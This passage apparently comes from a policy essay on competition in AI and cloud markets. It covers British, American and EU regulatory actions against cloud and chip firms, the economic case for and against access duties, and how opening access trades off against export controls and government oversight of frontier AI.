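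Britain has relied on promises from cloud providers. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation in July 2025 and found that Amazon and Microsoft, each with up to 40% of British cloud spending, had significant market power. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that the investigators could have imposed a remedy, but they recommended that the CMA use its newer powers over digital markets. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists what the two firms offered instead. They would drop *egress fees*, the charges for moving data out of a cloud, for customers switching providers, and lower them for customers using several clouds. They would also connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

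These commitments are not binding, and the CMA chose not to open a formal investigation of Amazon, as Tech Policy Press notes. By October the CMA thought the firms could do more, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). In November it asked software developers about two technical obstacles to using several clouds.

Egress fees matter a lot to a bank with petabytes of records, but hardly at all to a company training a model. At a typical list price of nine cents a gigabyte, moving the 5.6 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights to another cloud would cost about $500, while renting the chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run costs around $165 million. The European and British measures do little about the scarcity that worries Wheeler.

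The CMA also found a margin squeeze, in which Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much higher wholesale prices for some of its business software than it charges customers of its own cloud. The CMA saw no material progress by March, so it opened an investigation of Microsoft's business software, including the built-in AI assistants. In October it proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose binding rules on the company. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

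American agencies have worked case by case. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating whether Microsoft has illegally monopolised parts of business computing, including through its cloud and AI products. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported in February that at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors had received demands for information. John Lopatka, an antitrust scholar at Penn State who co-wrote a book on the 1990s Microsoft case, told ProPublica that the company's reported conduct "does echo the Microsoft case".

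The Justice Department is investigating Nvidia's deal with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology and hire its chief executive and other key staff. Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put the price at $20 billion and said the deal appeared to be structured to evade antitrust review. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* explains that the government would have to show that the arrangement worked as a merger, even though Groq still exists and the licence is not exclusive. Nvidia paid $6 billion in a similar deal with the AI developer Poolside and hired 109 of its staff.

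The closest thing to an access order in the United States came from a case about search engines. In September 2025, a federal judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and barred it from signing exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini assistant. Google appealed.

In *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* (2024), the competition economist Caffarra expected that common-carrier rules for AI models would be an "uphill battle" and that no rule could arrive soon enough to disperse the power of the largest firms. Caffarra was particularly sceptical of the Digital Markets Act, partly because it did not yet cover any cloud service. It now does, but almost 19 months will pass between the start of the investigation and the compliance date. Caffarra still thought non-discrimination rules might stop model developers from favouring their own applications,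 which is a more modest and more realistic aim.

### Suppliers abroad

The European Commission can regulate Amazon because Amazon wants to sell in Europe. A foreign company's factories abroad are harder to regulate. When the FCC made the Bells share their lines, the lines were in the United States and the Bells could not move them. The FCC could not order TSMC to reserve part of its production in Taiwan for small chip designers, because Taiwan's government decides which rules apply to factories there.

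| Layer | Main suppliers | Who could impose an access duty directly |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models and large clouds | American | The United States; others can set conditions for selling in their markets |
| Accelerator design | American | The same |
| Chip manufacturing and packaging | Mostly Taiwanese | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korean and American | South Korea and the United States |
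| Lithography | Dutch | The Netherlands and the EU |
| Refined minerals | Mostly Chinese | China |

Washington has more influence over TSMC and ASML than this table suggests, because both rely on American technology and customers. But it can block their sales to particular buyers more easily than it can make them sell to everyone, and a country with a small market can do neither. Suppliers can also withhold products in response to regulation. In 2024 Apple delayed several AI features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act.

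Governments outside the United States and China therefore have the least control over the layers where they depend most on others. They have a partial substitute for control over models, since a European company can download Kimi K3 without a regulator's help.

### The case for waiting

Even if AI companies turn out to have market power, Goldstein and Salib suggest doing "nothing, at least for now". They accept the usual objection to monopoly. A monopolist sets its price above cost, so some customers who would have paid the cost go without, a loss that economists call *deadweight loss*. But they weigh this loss against the incentive to innovate, as Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt did in their 1992 model of growth. In that model, a firm pays for research to win a temporary monopoly, which lasts until somebody improves on its product. Patents also encourage research by offering a temporary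 monopoly.

Simple arithmetic shows how a regulator could go wrong. If a new model costs F to develop, earns m in extra profit each month and stays ahead for T months, the developer recovers its investment only if:

m × T ≥ F

A model that costs $1 billion to train and leads for six months has to earn at least $167 million a month above its running costs to break even. If a price cap holds those earnings to $100 million a month, the developer loses $400 million. An access rule can also make training unprofitable, even without a price cap. If competitors use their access to catch up in three months instead of six, the developer needs to earn $333 million a month.

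Goldstein and Salib consider price and quality rules "especially pernicious" for this reason, and see little harm that such rules would fix. In 2025, for example, OpenAI replaced o3, which cost $10 per million input tokens, with the more capable GPT-5 at $1.25. They also cite an economics textbook's warning that regulation often remains after a natural monopoly ends. The American railways are the standard example. Once trucks began to compete with them, Congress kept regulating the railways and, in 1935, put trucks under rate regulation too, where they stayed until 1980.

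The argument is convincing against price caps on frontier models but weaker as a general case for doing nothing. If firms innovate most under moderate competition, as Aghion and Howitt found, a market with too little competition could progress faster with more. The market for frontier models may have about the right amount, as Goldstein and Salib think, but the market for accelerators, which Nvidia dominates, probably has too little.

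### Firms that own several layers

Goldstein and Salib analyse only the market for general-purpose models and set aside companies that also own clouds or design chips. They say it is hard to predict how such ownership affects market power, and give the example of Google, whose chips became a serious competitor to Nvidia's. Integration helped competition in that case, but it does not always do so.

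Microsoft's software prices are the best test of the incentive argument, because the CMA has already studied them. Microsoft charges customers more for its software if they run it on a rival's cloud, and the higher the extra charge, the less Microsoft has to improve its own cloud. If the FTC or the CMA banned the practice, Microsoft would still earn whatever its software and its cloud were worth to customers. The incentive argument justifies profits from making a better product, so it offers little defence of a charge that makes competitors' products worse.

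Google is a harder case because it rents chips to Anthropic though no rule requires it to, but a developer in which Google has no stake can't count on the same treatment. A non-discrimination rule would protect that developer at modest cost to Google. A duty to hand over a fixed share of its chips would do far more harm, because Google would have less reason to build data centres if it could not be sure of using them.

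The prospect of a payment like the $20 billion in the Groq deal surely encourages engineers to found chip companies. But if the best of these companies keep ending up inside Nvidia, customers pay for the innovation and still have one main supplier. Antitrust authorities can treat a deal that transfers a company's staff and technology as a merger, which does not require them to set prices or access rules. Caffarra made a similar proposal for investments in AI developers.

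These distinctions favour narrow rules. An AI developer that also sells applications should not be able to squeeze competitors who buy its model, and a cloud firm should not be able to penalise customers for using another cloud. Neither rule reduces what a company can earn from having the best model.

### Opening the market and controlling it

Export controls, customer checks and licences all depend on suppliers being able to refuse customers, and an access duty takes away some of that right. The two kinds of rule have already conflicted in Nvidia's case. When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, China's market regulator approved the deal on condition that Nvidia keep supplying accelerators to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. In 2022 the US government barred Nvidia from selling its best accelerators to China. In September 2025 the Chinese regulator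 announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions, without explaining how.

In the United States, a strict equal-terms rule would give a powerful new model to everyone at once, which conflicts with the early access for trusted partners in the June 2026 executive order. Wheeler's exception for safety and national security would allow that early access, but companies could abuse it. Before the Carterfone ruling, AT&T defended its ban on other firms' devices as necessary to protect the telephone network. An AI developer could similarly call a competitor's requests dangerous, and outsiders would struggle to check that claim while the government keeps its tests classified.

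How much control a government loses depends on what it opens:

| What becomes available | Who could still cut off a dangerous user |
|---|---|
| A closed model, through its developer's own service | The developer |
| Accelerators rented from a cloud firm | The cloud firm |
| Accelerators that a government owns | The government |
| A model's published weights | Nobody |

Wheeler's proposal for equal access to closed models leaves developers with almost all their control, since they still run the models, monitor their use and can withdraw them. Opening access to compute raises a different problem because it is meant to let more companies reach the frontier. With twenty frontier developers instead of five, officials would have four times as many to examine, and voluntary agreements among the developers would be harder to maintain. Developers facing more competition may also spend less time on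 safety tests.

Openness also has safety advantages. In June 2026 many businesses lost access to Fable 5 overnight because the government sent a letter to one company. Customers who can switch easily are less vulnerable to a bad decision by a developer or an official. People who fear that governments or companies will abuse central control over AI will see the loss of that control as a benefit.

### Can a policy do both?

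One compromise would apply equal-terms rules only to models below a capability threshold. The threshold could follow the abandoned diffusion rule of January 2025, which exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight one. On 3 December 2026, it would have been at the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have to sell any model below the threshold on equal terms, which would not release any capability the public lacks. They could restrict models above it until an open-weight model caught up, usually within three to seven months.

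Delayed access can hurt application companies because they often need the newest model. If Anthropic's coding product gets a new model on release day and a rival's product gets it three months later, the rival may lose its customers in the meantime. A regulator could require that any competitor that passes the same security checks get the model on the same day as the developer's own commercial products. The developer could still refuse customers on security grounds, but not because serving them was inconvenient.

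The Google search judgment is a working model of such a rule. To receive Google's data, a competitor has to meet security standards, accept audits and pose no risk to national security. Somebody still has to decide who qualifies, and the Justice Department could use that power to reward friends. But the judge set out the criteria in a public order, whereas the White House uses a secret framework for new models.

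Public computing also lets a government attach conditions to access, because it owns the computers. It can check who the users are, require safety tests and end projects that break the rules. The problem is scale. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly comparable to an H100 for training. Using all of them, at 34% of peak speed, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take about 21 months, and a 10²⁷ FLOP run, the size of today's leading models, would take 17 years. The EU's planned "gigafactories", with around 100,000 accelerators each, could finish the larger run in under a year. But while chip factories are at capacity, a government that buys accelerators mostly takes them from other buyers rather than adding to the total supply.

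None of these compromises works for published weights, because a developer can't check who downloads a model or switch off the copies. A government could at most require developers to wait between releasing a closed model and publishing its weights, so that software companies had time to find and fix flaws the model could exploit. Moonshot and other Chinese developers would not have to comply.
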